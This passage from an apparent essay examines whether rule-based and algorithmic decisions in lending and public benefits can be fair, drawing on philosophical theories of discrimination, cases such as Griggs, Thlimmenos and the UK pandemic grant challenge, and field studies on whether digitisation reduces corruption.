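Whether a prediction justifies a decision therefore depends on how much doubt remains and how much harm a mistake would do. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme case of a newborn whom the state would confine for life if a model predicted that the child would commit murder. Even if the model used every fact available at birth, its prediction would not justify the confinement.

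They give no formula, but a standard calculation captures part of the idea. Let p be the probability that an applicant defaults, L the lender's loss from a default, and H the harm to someone refused who would have repaid. Refusing does less harm on average than lending only if

p × L > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + L).

If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a default, the lender should refuse only applicants who are more than 50% likely to default. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. The patient, with a 30% risk, would get the loan in both cases. As the harm of a wrongful refusal grows relative to that of a default, the threshold approaches 100%. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it rejected mandatory death sentences because a penalty so serious and irrevocable required attention to the individual offender.

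The formula doesn't account for how uncertain the estimate of p is. If 3,000 of 10,000 similar borrowers defaulted, the true rate is almost certainly close to 30%. If 3 of 10 did, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cen and Raghavan want the decider to consider this uncertainty and, when it is too great, to choose the less harmful option.

In lending, that advice would give the benefit of the doubt to applicants the lender knows little about, so some would do better by withholding information. It is also unclear which option is less harmful when the lending budget is fixed, since a loan to one applicant means a refusal for another.

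Cen and Raghavan would require decision-makers to justify a system before using it. Decision-makers would have to assess the harm it could do, defend how much it takes into account about each person, and show that it either allows for uncertainty or explains the uncertainty clearly to whoever makes the final decision. Someone who lost out could then challenge the decision in three stages, modelled on American employment discrimination cases. First, the challenger shows that the decision-maker failed in one of these duties. The decision-maker may then answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately. Finally, the challenger can still win by describing a workable alternative.

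Someone challenging a decision doesn't have to prove that it was mistaken. A refused borrower, for example, can't show that they would have repaid. Cen and Raghavan imagine a system that decides by flipping a coin. It would be right about some people, but nobody should use it for sentencing. A system can also make a mistake about someone without violating their right, if the decision-maker took enough care.

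Their proposal is about learned scores, but the 24-month cutoff would also do badly by the same standard. The agency could learn a good deal by adding one question to the form, and it would struggle to explain why it hadn't done so.

### Does anyone judge a case purely on its merits?

Schauer argues that even careful decision-makers rely on generalisations. This objection threatens the whole contrast between judging individuals and applying generalisations. His draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) makes the argument through a real lawsuit. At about one in the morning in January 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, had a licence to run buses on that route, and its timetable fitted. The court would not let a jury consider her claim, saying that even if the mathematical chances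 favoured her, she had no direct evidence that the bus was Rapid Transit's.

Schauer imagines Smith testifying that she saw the company's name on the bus as it drove away, from 300 feet, on a foggy night and without her glasses. The court would almost certainly have let the jury hear this testimony, although it is much weaker evidence than the licence and the timetable.

He then imagines a blind passenger in Smith's car who testifies that he heard a bus. The passenger is clearly generalising from past experience, in which sounds like that usually turned out to be buses. Sighted witnesses do the same with what they see, but so quickly that they don't notice. In an everyday example from Liu and Liang (2020), someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that they are a couple is relying on who usually talks that way.

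Evidence about the particular case can also mislead people into ignoring the general pattern. Schauer borrows a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. Most people blame the blue company. But the probability that the taxi was green is

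(0.85 × 0.2) ÷ (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.17 ÷ 0.29, or about 59%.

A loan officer who interviews the patient is in the same position as these witnesses. If she decides that the patient is honest, has recovered well and will keep the new job, she is relying on how honest people tend to talk, how patients with that cancer tend to do, and how long people tend to stay in such jobs. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao 2023) makes the same comparison for bail. A judge who considers a defendant's demeanour, drug use and lack of steady work generalises as much as a risk score does, and the main difference is that somebody has tested the score's generalisations.

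I think this rules out individual justice in its strictest form. If it means setting aside everything learned from earlier cases, no human can provide it, so the claim that only humans can is false.

Schauer does allow that some decisions are more particular than others, and a weaker version of the ideal can build on that. Barocas (2019), in *Profiling and Particularity*, quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. This definition doesn't require the decider to be human. Because information costs money, a decider may sometimes be justified in falling short of this standard. Barocas suggests that people object most when a decider could easily have avoided the error. The patient can fairly complain that the agency didn't ask a question that takes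 a minute to answer.

Another defence concerns how evidence relates to the facts of the case. Chiao discusses a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict any of them on that figure alone. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain this reluctance using the idea of sensitivity. Based on the figure, we would believe a prisoner guilty even if he were the innocent one, whereas an eyewitness would probably not have named him if he were innocent. They add that if courts convicted on such figures, a prisoner in the yard would have less reason to stay out of the attack.

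Chiao replies that evidence can be sensitive in one case and still do worse than statistics over many cases. Insisting on individual proof can also leave injustice uncorrected. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man facing execution in Georgia used statistics to show that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because the statistics did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

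Sensitivity matters most when the question is what someone did, such as whether a claimant lied on a form. Whether the patient will repay is a question about the future, so the answer can only be a probability.

### What a person can add

Defenders of human judgement can accept all this and still say that a caseworker, unlike a checklist, can notice a relevant fact that nobody listed, listen to the applicant's reasons, and answer for the decision afterwards. These are good arguments against the 24-month rule, but they need reconsidering now that a language model can read the patient's letter, work out that the patient spent the missing year having chemotherapy, and request the hospital's dates.

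Software can now notice relevant facts that a rule does not list, which only people could do before. Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most data-driven rules had fixed inputs, whereas a judge could take account of something new. A language model is not limited to a fixed list of inputs. King's Digital Lab's *Algorithmic Justice, Beyond Binary* describes a prototype for traffic offences that takes in a free-text statement from the defendant, where a magistrate might find mitigating circumstances. According to the same project, overwhelmed magistrates often miss critical details, so a magistrate may not read the statement carefully.

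Schauer's argument also applies to the objection that a model only matches patterns in its training data, as Chiao described language models in 2023. If a judge's sense of what matters comes from past cases, then learning from past text does not count against a model. How well each handles unusual cases matters more, and only testing can show that.

A model that weighs pleas also applies a standard, so applicants lose the predictability of a published rule. It may also once again favour applicants who write more fluent letters.

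Listening to someone's reasons is a way to get information and a way to show respect. A model can certainly get the information, but it is less suited to showing respect, which Cen and Raghavan connect with dignity as recognition, the idea that others should acknowledge what is particular about a person. A patient who gets a detailed reply to every point from a model may feel better heard than one whose letter an official skimmed. Another patient who gets the same kind of reply may feel that nobody listened, and it is hard to say that either is wrong.

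The strongest argument for having an official decide is that she can be held accountable. She can be disciplined or made to face the applicant at a hearing, and a model can't. A model can write out reasons for a refusal, but these may not be what produced it. The official could still adopt a model's assessment and take responsibility for it, provided she has the time to read the file and the authority to disagree. Her signature adds very little if she has to sign 200 files in a morning.

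So the case for a human decider now depends more on what people owe each other than on what they can perceive. This claim is narrower than Binns's, but better software is less likely to undermine it.

### Equity and mercy

The patient claims that the refusal is a mistake, and describing a waiver as merciful, as people often do, understates that claim. The patient is asking for equity, which corrects a rule when following it would be unjust. Mercy means imposing less than justice permits, usually a lighter punishment or a smaller debt. Suppose a borrower gambled away his repayments and owes a late fee under a fair rule. If the agency waives the fee because his daughter is ill, it is being merciful, and he would have had no grounds for complaint if it had insisted on payment.

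Aristotle's account slightly blurs the line between equity and mercy. He also describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than their due even with the law on their side, which sounds like mercy. Beever reads this as a matter of justice beyond the law, and gives the example of an English cricket club that paid damages to a woman hit by a ball. The House of Lords later ruled that the club had not been negligent, but the club never asked for its money back. The club acted equitably if fairness required it to bear her loss, but it was simply generous if she had no claim of any kind.

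The difference between mercy and equity affects who may depart from a rule. Creditors can forgive what is owed to them, but a judge has no right to forgive a debt owed to someone else, and an official who forgives a public debt is giving away other people's money. A judge or official who reduces a debt on grounds of equity doesn't need the creditor's permission, because the creditor was never justly entitled to the full amount.

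It also affects what an agency can automate. A good equitable reason applies to everyone in the same position, so once the agency has accepted the patient's argument, it should rewrite the rule to count documented treatment. Software can then apply the corrected rule to the next patient. Mercy is harder to automate. If the agency programs its system to cancel the late fee for every borrower with a sick child, those borrowers no longer need mercy, because under the new rule they don't owe the fee.

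## When the same rule for everyone counts as discrimination

An agency that rewrites its rule to count months of cancer treatment admits that the old rule was mistaken, but not necessarily that it was discriminatory.

The agency refuses three people because each has under 24 months' continuous employment: the recovered patient, the woman back from maternity leave, and the worker whose last employer collapsed because of a director's fraud. If all three would have repaid, they can complain that the rule is over-inclusive. Whether they can also complain of discrimination depends on what "discrimination" means.

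The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* first defines discriminating against someone as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. This definition covers the worker too, since having a bankrupt former employer is a trait. Many philosophers therefore restrict the traits that count. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen limits them to socially salient ones, which affect how people deal with each other in many areas of life, as race, sex and religion do. Others count only traits that mark out a disadvantaged group. A former employer's bankruptcy doesn't qualify on either view, so the worker can complain only that the rule is bad.

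The returning mother's complaint relates to her sex, and the patient's to a history of serious illness, which can affect job interviews and insurance applications for years. British law treats cancer as a disability from the day of diagnosis, and generally protects people who have recovered from it.

"Because" is the other difficult word in the definition. On a motivational reading, the trait has to be among the decider's reasons. On an explanatory reading, the trait only has to explain why the person lost out, even if nobody at the agency considered it. Only the explanatory reading allows for indirect discrimination.

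Whether any discrimination is direct or indirect therefore depends on the wording of the agency's specification. If it counts sick leave and military service as employment but not maternity leave, the agency has singled out mothers, which looks like direct discrimination. If it treats every absence from work as a break in employment, any discrimination is indirect.

### What makes discrimination wrong

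Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by denying their equal moral worth. An act's meaning depends on history and convention, not on what the discriminator intended or how the victim felt. An employer who fires a woman for being a woman demeans her because employers have a long record of firing women for their sex. Firing people for having three-syllable surnames would be bizarre but not demeaning, since it has no such history. Hellman adds that the discriminator must have power over the victim, as a lender or a benefits agency usually does.

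It is hard to find an insult in a plain 24-month requirement, but easier in a specification that lists maternity leave beside unexplained absence as time that doesn't count. Learned scores fit the theory badly, because a weight that no applicant sees can hardly express anything.

Hellman explains indirect discrimination differently, as compounding injustice. Suppose a racial minority has had worse schooling because of past discrimination. An employer who decides whom to dismiss by level of education adds to the earlier injustice. A learned score could do the same to women whose savings are low because earlier employers underpaid them. The argument doesn't apply to the recovered patient, because cancer is a misfortune and not an injustice.

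Critics doubt that social meaning matters in its own right. A tourist who innocently uses a slur in a foreign language and hurts nobody doesn't seem to have done wrong. If the slur does hurt someone, or the tourist should have known better, the harm or the carelessness explains the wrong.

Benjamin Eidelson (2015) argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when the discriminator's deliberation shows disrespect for people's equality or autonomy. Someone disrespects another person's equality by giving that person's interests less weight than other people's for no good reason. On this account, discrimination can be intrinsically wrong even if the discriminator feels no hatred and holds no false belief.

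Treating people as individuals is part of respecting their autonomy. Eidelson's earlier *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) explains it as respect for a person's standing as an individual, and denies that it means giving up generalisations. For a lender, that presumably means giving weight to what applicants have done with their own lives, where the evidence is easy to get. The patient's nine years at one firm are such evidence, and the agency ignores them.

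By the same reasoning, using a crude rule may respect the individuality of the man who drifts from job to job more than using a sophisticated score would, even if the score is more accurate. The 24-month rule relies on his own employment record, whereas a learned score that used his postcode would rely partly on his neighbours' behaviour. Software doesn't deliberate, so on Eidelson's account any disrespect must come from the people who chose the inputs or didn't bother to check them.

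Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. He gives extra weight to harm that falls on those who are already badly off, and he counts the small contributions that many separate acts make to a group's disadvantage. He also denies that people have a general right to be treated as individuals. On his view, ignoring someone's circumstances isn't wrong in itself if the generalisation leaves nobody worse off in a way that matters.

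This is the easiest theory to apply to software, because an auditor can count effects without asking about motives or meanings. But it can lead to uncomfortable trade-offs. Suppose the 24-month rule wrongly refuses 140 people, 80 of them women, and a learned score would wrongly refuse 100 people, 85 of them women. The score would harm 40 fewer people overall but five more women. Someone who cares only about total harm will prefer the score, while someone who gives priority to the worse off must first ask how badly off the women are and how much each refusal harms them.

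The usual objection is that discrimination can be harmless. Suppose a lender turns a woman away because of her sex, she never learns why, and the next day another bank offers her a cheaper loan. She is better off, but most people would say that the first lender wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the lender showed a bad character without acting wrongly, or that she did lose something by being denied this particular loan, but neither answer is entirely satisfactory.

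Lippert-Rasmussen has come to doubt that any single theory is enough. *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) finds that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations can each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but explain indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well. Some philosophers have therefore turned to accounts with several parts. Sophia Moreau's includes deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices about one's life without having to treat a trait such as one's sex as a constant burden. *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* argues that indirect discrimination can take this freedom away, just as direct discrimination can.

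Her idea fits the employment rule well. A woman who knows the rule may put off having a child until her loan comes through, while a man planning a family needn't think about it. People have a right to this freedom only where it doesn't unduly set back the interests of others, so the agency's losses still matter. But the theory accounts for a burden that a count of refusals would miss, because the agency records a woman who postpones a pregnancy and gets her loan as a success.

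### Statistical discrimination

Judging people by the average of a group they belong to is called statistical discrimination. It is most controversial when applied to groups such as women or racial minorities.

Suppose a lender finds that 12% of women aged 25 to 35 fall behind on repayments, against 8% of men of that age, and sets a higher cutoff for those women. The figures are correct and the lender has no hostility toward women. But 88 of every 100 of these women would have kept up their payments, and the lender holds them to a stricter test because of the other 12. On the motivational reading, this is direct discrimination because sex is among the lender's reasons, even though the main reason is profit.

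The theories differ on how bad this is. For Hellman, much depends on how lenders have treated women in the past. Eidelson would ask whether the lender ignored better evidence about each woman's own conduct. Lippert-Rasmussen would add up the consequences, including those for men, who might pay more if the lender stopped using sex as a factor.

Deleting sex from the data doesn't end the problem, because a learned score can still reflect much of the same pattern through part-time hours and gaps in employment. In an extreme case, one input might identify every member of a group and nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proposal by Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen to call the use of such a perfect proxy "non-direct" discrimination, neither direct nor indirect. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), however, the House of Lords found that a council had directly discriminated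 by sex when it let people of state pension age swim free, because that age was 60 for women and 65 for men.

An auditor might test whether a score discriminates by changing the sex in a woman's file and running it again. If the model has no field for sex, the score won't change. The auditor could also remove her maternity leave, since a man wouldn't have taken it, and then the score may well change. To choose between these tests, the auditor has to know already whether a penalty for maternity leave is a penalty for being a woman, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. The philosopher Lily Hu has raised this problem of circularity for causal tests of discrimination in general.

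### The legal tests

A claimant alleging direct discrimination has to show that she was treated worse than someone in comparable circumstances was, or would have been, and that a protected characteristic was a reason for it. The decision-maker need not have been hostile. British law rarely accepts a justification for direct discrimination, and the main exception is age.

The idea that an evenly applied requirement can be unlawful took hold in American employment law with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black employees at a North Carolina power station in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in any other department. It dropped that policy in 1965 but made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of the department. On 2 July 1965, the day the new civil rights law took effect, it also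 began requiring new recruits to the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests. About half of all high school graduates would have scored below the pass marks.

A lower court upheld the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose and the company had applied them fairly to Black and white employees alike. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer must show that a requirement which shuts out Black workers is related to the job. Duke Power could not show this. White employees hired before the company required a diploma had continued to do the same jobs well and win promotions without one.

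The justices in *Griggs* said that Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications. An employer could keep a test that measured ability to do the work, even if one group did worse on it. The case concerned employment, and its application to credit is more contested.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets out a similar test in four parts, which the Court of Appeal's *The Motherhood Plan v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2021) quotes in a case about pandemic grants:

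1. The decider applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone.
2. It puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The decider cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant doesn't have to explain why her group does worse. Lady Hale, then a Supreme Court judge, gave the example of chess. There is no generally accepted explanation for why women have lower chess grades on average, but an employer who demanded a high grade would still put them at a disadvantage. A claimant challenging a score produced by machine learning can therefore rely on the results without understanding the model. She does need separate figures for men and women, which a lender may never have collected.

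Suppose that half of the loan agency's 1,000 applicants are women, and that it refuses 130 women and 70 men. The refusal rate is 26% for women and 14% for men. The returning mother is one of the 130, and she would have met the requirement if she had not taken leave. The agency must now justify the rule.

Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim. British courts usually break proportionality into four questions: whether the aim is important enough, whether the rule is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive rule would have achieved it, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. The rule is rationally connected to the aim because applicants with short employment default six times as often as the rest.

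The agency could use a less intrusive rule that counts maternity leave as employment. Suppose that 50 of the 130 women refused fall short only because of maternity leave, and that five of them would default. Under the new rule, the agency would refuse 80 women instead of 130, lowering the refusal rate for women to 16%. It would make five more bad loans and 45 more good ones. Unless leave is expensive to verify, the agency will struggle to show that it needs its current rule.

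### A duty to make exceptions

In 1983 a Greek military tribunal convicted Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing to wear a uniform. He spent two years and a day in prison. In 1988 he came second of 60 candidates in an examination for 12 chartered accountant posts, but the profession's board refused to appoint him because the law excluded anyone convicted of a serious crime.

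In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), before the European Court of Human Rights, the Greek government made a standard formal-equality argument. It argued that the law was neutral because it was general. It said the board had no power to consider why someone had offended, and would also have excluded an Orthodox or Catholic Christian with a similar criminal conviction.

Seventeen judges unanimously found against Greece. Until then the court had found discrimination where a state treated people in similar situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. It now held that a state also discriminates if it fails, without such a justification, to treat differently people "whose situations are significantly different". Greece was entitled to keep some offenders out of accountancy, but refusing to wear a uniform on religious grounds is not evidence of dishonesty. Nor could the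 exclusion be justified as a punishment, because Thlimmenos had already served his sentence.

The judges accepted that the board had no choice under Greek law, but they still found Greece at fault for passing a law without suitable exceptions. By the same reasoning, a public agency could not excuse a discriminatory refusal by explaining that its software allows no other result.

But the judgment doesn't require officials to decide every case on its merits. Greece could have added an exception to the rule for conscientious objectors, which a clerk or a computer could then apply. Somebody would still have to decide whether an objector was sincere. The court noted only that nothing in the file contradicted Thlimmenos.

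The judgment also doesn't give everyone a right to have their circumstances considered. Thlimmenos relied on an article of the European Convention on Human Rights that forbids discrimination only in connection with the other rights the Convention protects. Access to a profession isn't one of them, and the case succeeded because it concerned freedom of religion. The worker whose employer collapsed has no comparable right to rely on.

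### Grants for the self-employed

A British scheme from the first Covid lockdown comes closer to the 24-month rule. In March 2020 the government promised grants to self-employed people whose trade the pandemic had damaged. Officials worked out the main structure in about a week and automated as much as they could. The formula for three months' support was

grant = 3 × 80% × (average annual profit ÷ 12), up to a maximum of £7,500.

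For most people the average covered the three tax years to 2018–19. Kerry Chamberlain, a self-employed energy analyst, had taken 39 weeks' maternity leave in each of 2017–18 and 2018–19. Suppose a woman with the same pattern of leave normally makes £24,000 a year, and her profits fall in proportion to her time off. Her profits for the three years are £24,000, £6,000 and £6,000, an average of £12,000, so her grant is £2,400. Without the leave it would have been £4,800.

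Chamberlain and a charity, The Motherhood Plan, challenged the scheme. A High Court judge found no discrimination, partly because the same rule applied to everyone and the lower grants reflected lower past earnings. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It wrote that the fact that the same rule applies to everyone "cannot of course be an answer", because that is true of every case of indirect discrimination.

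They had to deal with an awkward precedent, *Barry v Midland Bank* (1999). A woman who had gone part-time after having a child received redundancy pay based on her final, part-time salary. The House of Lords found no discrimination, because the payment was meant to cushion the loss of her current wage, which was part-time. The pandemic grants also replaced current income, but they used past profits to estimate it, and that estimate was especially likely to be too low for recent mothers.

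This distinction matters for other automated decisions. The loan agency uses months of employment only as evidence of whether someone will repay, so a returning mother can complain if that evidence is especially misleading for women like her. The recovered patient could make much the same argument. The judges also accepted that people who had recovered from a serious illness might bring a similar claim over the grants, if the law recognised them as a group with its own status.

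The government then had to justify the formula. It cited speed, low cost, protection against fraud and the risk of creating new anomalies. Tax returns were the only verified information it had about self-employed people's profits, and they didn't show breaks of less than a year. Adjusting the formula for mothers would have meant relying on their own reports. An official added that a simple scheme was easier to use for people with little English or little experience of official forms.

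The claimants had good replies. The government already trusted every applicant to certify that the pandemic had hurt their business, so a few more unverified statements would have added little risk. It had also managed to amend the scheme that July for some parents who had not qualified at all.

The court nevertheless accepted the government's case. The judges thought that, given time, officials might have found a way to assess recent mothers separately, but only by sacrificing speed, simplicity and verifiability in an emergency. They also scrutinised the scheme less closely than they might have if the discrimination had been direct, partly because the scheme was a matter of economic policy. They left open whether the mothers could also have relied on *Thlimmenos*.

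So the mothers lost the case even though they won the argument about discrimination. Replying to a later parliamentary question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces as *Question to the HM Treasury*, the Treasury welcomed the ruling that the scheme "did not unlawfully discriminate". That is accurate but leaves out the finding that the formula put recent mothers at a disadvantage the government had to justify.

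An agency with an ordinary loan scheme couldn't rely on this defence in full, because it has had years to design its rule and can ask applicants for proof of leave before it pays out. The need to verify applicants' claims is a more durable defence than simplicity, because better software can't check a fact that nobody has recorded.

### Is unequal application the only real discrimination?

The lower court in *Griggs* and the Greek government shared the respectable view that people suffer discrimination when officials apply a rule to them unequally, not when they merely dislike its results. Eidelson defends a related philosophical view, that discrimination in the proper sense requires the trait to play a part in the decision-maker's thinking.

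Eidelson gives two reasons why unequal effects alone don't amount to discrimination. If they did, a government that failed to increase spending on middle schools would be discriminating, since poorly served groups would suffer most. The broad definition also blurs the difference between indifference and hatred, and most people regard hatred as the central case of discrimination. He sees laws against unjustified effects as a social programme for opening up opportunities, which a legislature may adopt without accusing anyone of a wrong, and he doesn't conclude that such laws are mistaken.

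There is also a rule-of-law objection, because "proportionate" is a very open standard. An agency can't tell from the statute whether its 24-month rule is lawful, and may find out only when it loses in court. Lord Reed, the president of Britain's Supreme Court, has warned that it is easy to show that a policy affects some group differently, and that campaigners who lose in Parliament often try again in court. Scalia's objections to judges who decide "on balance" apply fully here.

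But the narrow view is too lenient on deciders who prefer not to know whom their rules hurt. By Hayek's reasoning, an agency takes a side if it adopts a rule after learning from old files whom the rule will hurt. On the narrow view, the agency still hasn't discriminated against women if sex played no part in its reasons. Moreau compares such conduct to negligence, which is disrespectful because the decider gives other people's interests less weight than its own. Indirect discrimination is therefore a wrong even on an account that, like Eidelson's, is based on disrespect.

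The American legal scholar Peter Westen thought the problem was the idea of equality itself, which he called "empty" in a well-known 1982 article. Aristotle had already recognized that "treat like cases alike" needs a further standard to determine which cases are alike. Westen argued that once we have that standard, we can apply it directly, and equality adds nothing. In the Greek case, the standard might be that accountancy should exclude only people whose past casts doubt on their honesty. Thlimmenos's conviction cast no such doubt, so we can conclude that his exclusion was wrong without comparing him with other offenders.

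Westen's argument works well for the recovered patient, who complains that the agency ignored good evidence of reliability. That complaint would be fair even if nobody else had ever applied.

It works less well when a complaint depends on what other people get. British officials considered adapting the pandemic scheme for military reservists only. Suppose the loan agency owes nobody an exception, but decides to count reservists' months of service as employment and still refuses to count maternity leave. The returning mother now has a complaint she didn't have before. The agency could resolve it by taking the exception away from the reservists, but that wouldn't resolve a claim that she had a right to a loan.

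Westen could reply that a further standard, perhaps one against valuing soldiers above mothers, must explain why the two cases are alike. He would be right, but that standard is about how the agency treats some people compared with others, so the explanation still depends partly on equality.

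## Whether removing discretion reduces corruption

A loan agency that counts reservists' service but not maternity leave does so openly, and a court can ask it to explain why. An official who approves friends' applications and delays strangers' also treats like cases differently, but in secret and often for money. Many governments hope that software will stop this kind of corruption. Researchers can test whether it does, but they can't test the arguments about domination or respect in the same way.

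### What an official has to sell

An applicant with 30 months' employment plainly qualifies for the loan, but a loan officer can still extort money by mislaying the file or asking for one more document, then hinting that $20 would speed things up. An applicant with eight months' employment might instead collude with the officer, offering $200 to record 24 months. Collusion is harder to stop than extortion because both people gain from it and neither will complain.

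Extortion and collusion both depend on an official who can withhold, delay or grant something. If software takes the application, checks the months against payroll records and sends the money, the officer can't hold up an applicant who qualifies or approve one who doesn't, and so has nothing to offer in return for a bribe.

In 1988 the economist Robert Klitgaard put the idea into a formula, which Santiso (2022), in *Govtech against corruption*, applies to digital government:

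corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

Monopoly here means applicants can't get the same thing from another official. Accountability means that somebody is likely to find out about a bribe and act on it.

The formula is more a slogan than arithmetic. A clerk who alone can issue a licence but must issue it to everyone who asks has a complete monopoly and still has nothing to sell. Multiplying monopoly by discretion would therefore be more accurate than adding them. The formula also leaves out the benefits of discretion. Read literally, it implies that a government should stop tax inspectors from using what they know about which firms cheat.

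For a long time the evidence was indirect. *Reducing bureaucratic corruption* (Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 260 studies and found that corruption tends to be higher where officials have more discretion. In a survey of 800 South Korean officials, for example, those whose supervisors delegated more to them were more tolerant of corruption in a hypothetical scenario. But corrupt officials may seek out jobs with more discretion, and the review found no study that had directly tested whether removing discretion reduces corruption. Santiso still considered the causal question unsettled in 2022.

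### Identity cards, benefit payments and tax returns

A nearly direct test took place in La Paz in late 2009, when Bolivia's national police were moving identity-card renewals onto computers but couldn't afford to convert every desk at once. In *Computers and Discretion*, Chong, Velásquez and Yáñez-Pagans followed applicants whom the police assigned, in effect at random, to one of 41 tables, 18 of them digital. The police inked each applicant's thumb so that nobody could leave and re-enter to get a better table.

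At a manual table, the officer went down to a basement archive of more than a million paper records, filed by surname, and either found the applicant's record or reported it missing. The applicant then had to pay a fee in one office and have a photograph taken in another building. At a digital table, the officer called up the record on a screen, took the photograph and printed the card.

Applicants at digital tables were 23 percentage points more likely to complete the renewal. The gain was 27 to 29 points for women and 18 or 19 for men. Those who finished at digital tables also took about 40% less time. When a computer broke down, which happened often, the officer had to work by hand for the rest of the day. On those days completion fell by about 23 points at the same table with the same officer, and it recovered once the computer was working again. So the result can't be due to more helpful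 officers happening to get the digital tables.

The digital tables also narrowed the gaps between groups. Other things being equal, rural applicants had been about 11 percentage points less likely than urban applicants to complete a manual renewal, and women in indigenous dress almost 11 points less likely than other women. At the digital tables, the gap for indigenous dress shrank by about six points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Rural women became about six points more likely than urban women to complete a renewal. Rural men were still less likely than urban men to complete one, but the gap shrank.

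It is less certain that bribery explains these gaps, because nobody recorded bribes at the tables. In 2011 Chong and colleagues surveyed about 780 people who had been through the same office. At least 62% said an officer had asked for an extra payment or hinted at one, and every rural respondent reported an offer of "help". Rural applicants made good targets because they had more to lose by going home without a card. Suppose a day's work is worth $4 and the bus fare from a distant village is $8. Someone who lives nearby would pay up to $4 to avoid coming back another day, while someone from the village would pay up to $12.

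But the survey didn't compare digital tables with manual ones. The computers also put nearly every step at one desk, which would help people who found the building confusing. Even honest officers must sometimes have failed to find a file in the basement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the manual process hurt disadvantaged people than that computers stopped bribes.

It also concerned a decision that is unusually easy to make by rule. Everyone in the queue had obtained a card before and was entitled to another, so the digital process could remove the officers' power to stall without wrongly refusing anyone. The 24-month rule, by contrast, wrongly refuses many people.

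Studies of benefit payments offer more direct support, because researchers can trace the payments. Gans-Morse and colleagues describe a trial in India, covering nearly 19 million people, in which biometric smart cards substantially reduced the embezzlement of government payments. A trial in Bihar introduced an electronic system for sending public works money to village bodies. Spending fell, but workers reported earning as much as before, so the difference had probably been going to officials. Officials in those districts also declared fewer assets afterwards.

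Taxes are a harder case, because some taxpayers want a pliable official. Firms in Tajikistan used to file their returns in person, with officials who dealt with the same firms month after month. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) reports an experiment on online filing with 1,498 small and medium-sized firms in the capital, Dushanbe. Randomly chosen firms received training and help with registration, and 93% of them took up e-filing, compared with 60% of the firms left to register by themselves. The results therefore describe the third or so of firms that e-filed only because they had help.

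E-filing saved these firms almost five hours a month, but on average it had no detectable effect on the taxes or bribes they paid. The tax authority had already scored each firm's risk of evasion, and the average combined opposite changes in high-risk and low-risk firms. E-filing doubled the tax paid by firms with above-median scores. Under e-filing, firms with lower scores paid fewer bribes, and there were signs that they also paid less tax.

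Okunogbe and Pouliquen conclude from interviews that officials had been colluding with the high-risk firms to reduce the firms' tax bills. The low-risk firms seem to have suffered extortion, and some said officials had made them pay more than they owed to meet revenue targets. Another possibility is that officials had been preventing some evasion by the low-risk firms, which evaded more once nobody went through their returns with them in person.

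The effects of the training faded. Within six months, 22% of the high-risk firms that had received help stopped e-filing, compared with 9% of the low-risk ones, and after a year Okunogbe and Pouliquen found no effect on bribes. Firms that officials extort have good reason to file online, but firms that collude with officials will go back to paper if they can, so a government that wants to stop collusion probably has to make the automated route compulsory.

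### When officials know more than the formula

Senegal's tax inspectors traditionally chose which firms to audit, which would let a corrupt inspector threaten one firm and spare another. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which inspectors kept choosing about half of the audits and a risk score chose most of the others. The score compared each firm's tax returns with customs and procurement records, and flagged firms whose figures were unusual compared with those of similar firms. It was a coded rule rather than a learned one, partly because there were too few past audit results to learn from.

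Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score than audits they chose themselves. The score-selected audits also found 47% less evasion and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put the figures at 18 points and 89%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

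The rule covered only the choice of firm, so this result doesn't show that a fixed rule has no effect on corruption. Inspectors could still skip an audit, put less work into one or go easy on a firm that bribed them, and the experiment didn't change their pay or career prospects. Brockmeyer and colleagues think the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor data explain the result. The outside records covered only about 28% of taxpayers. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning score would have only moderately increased the evasion found.

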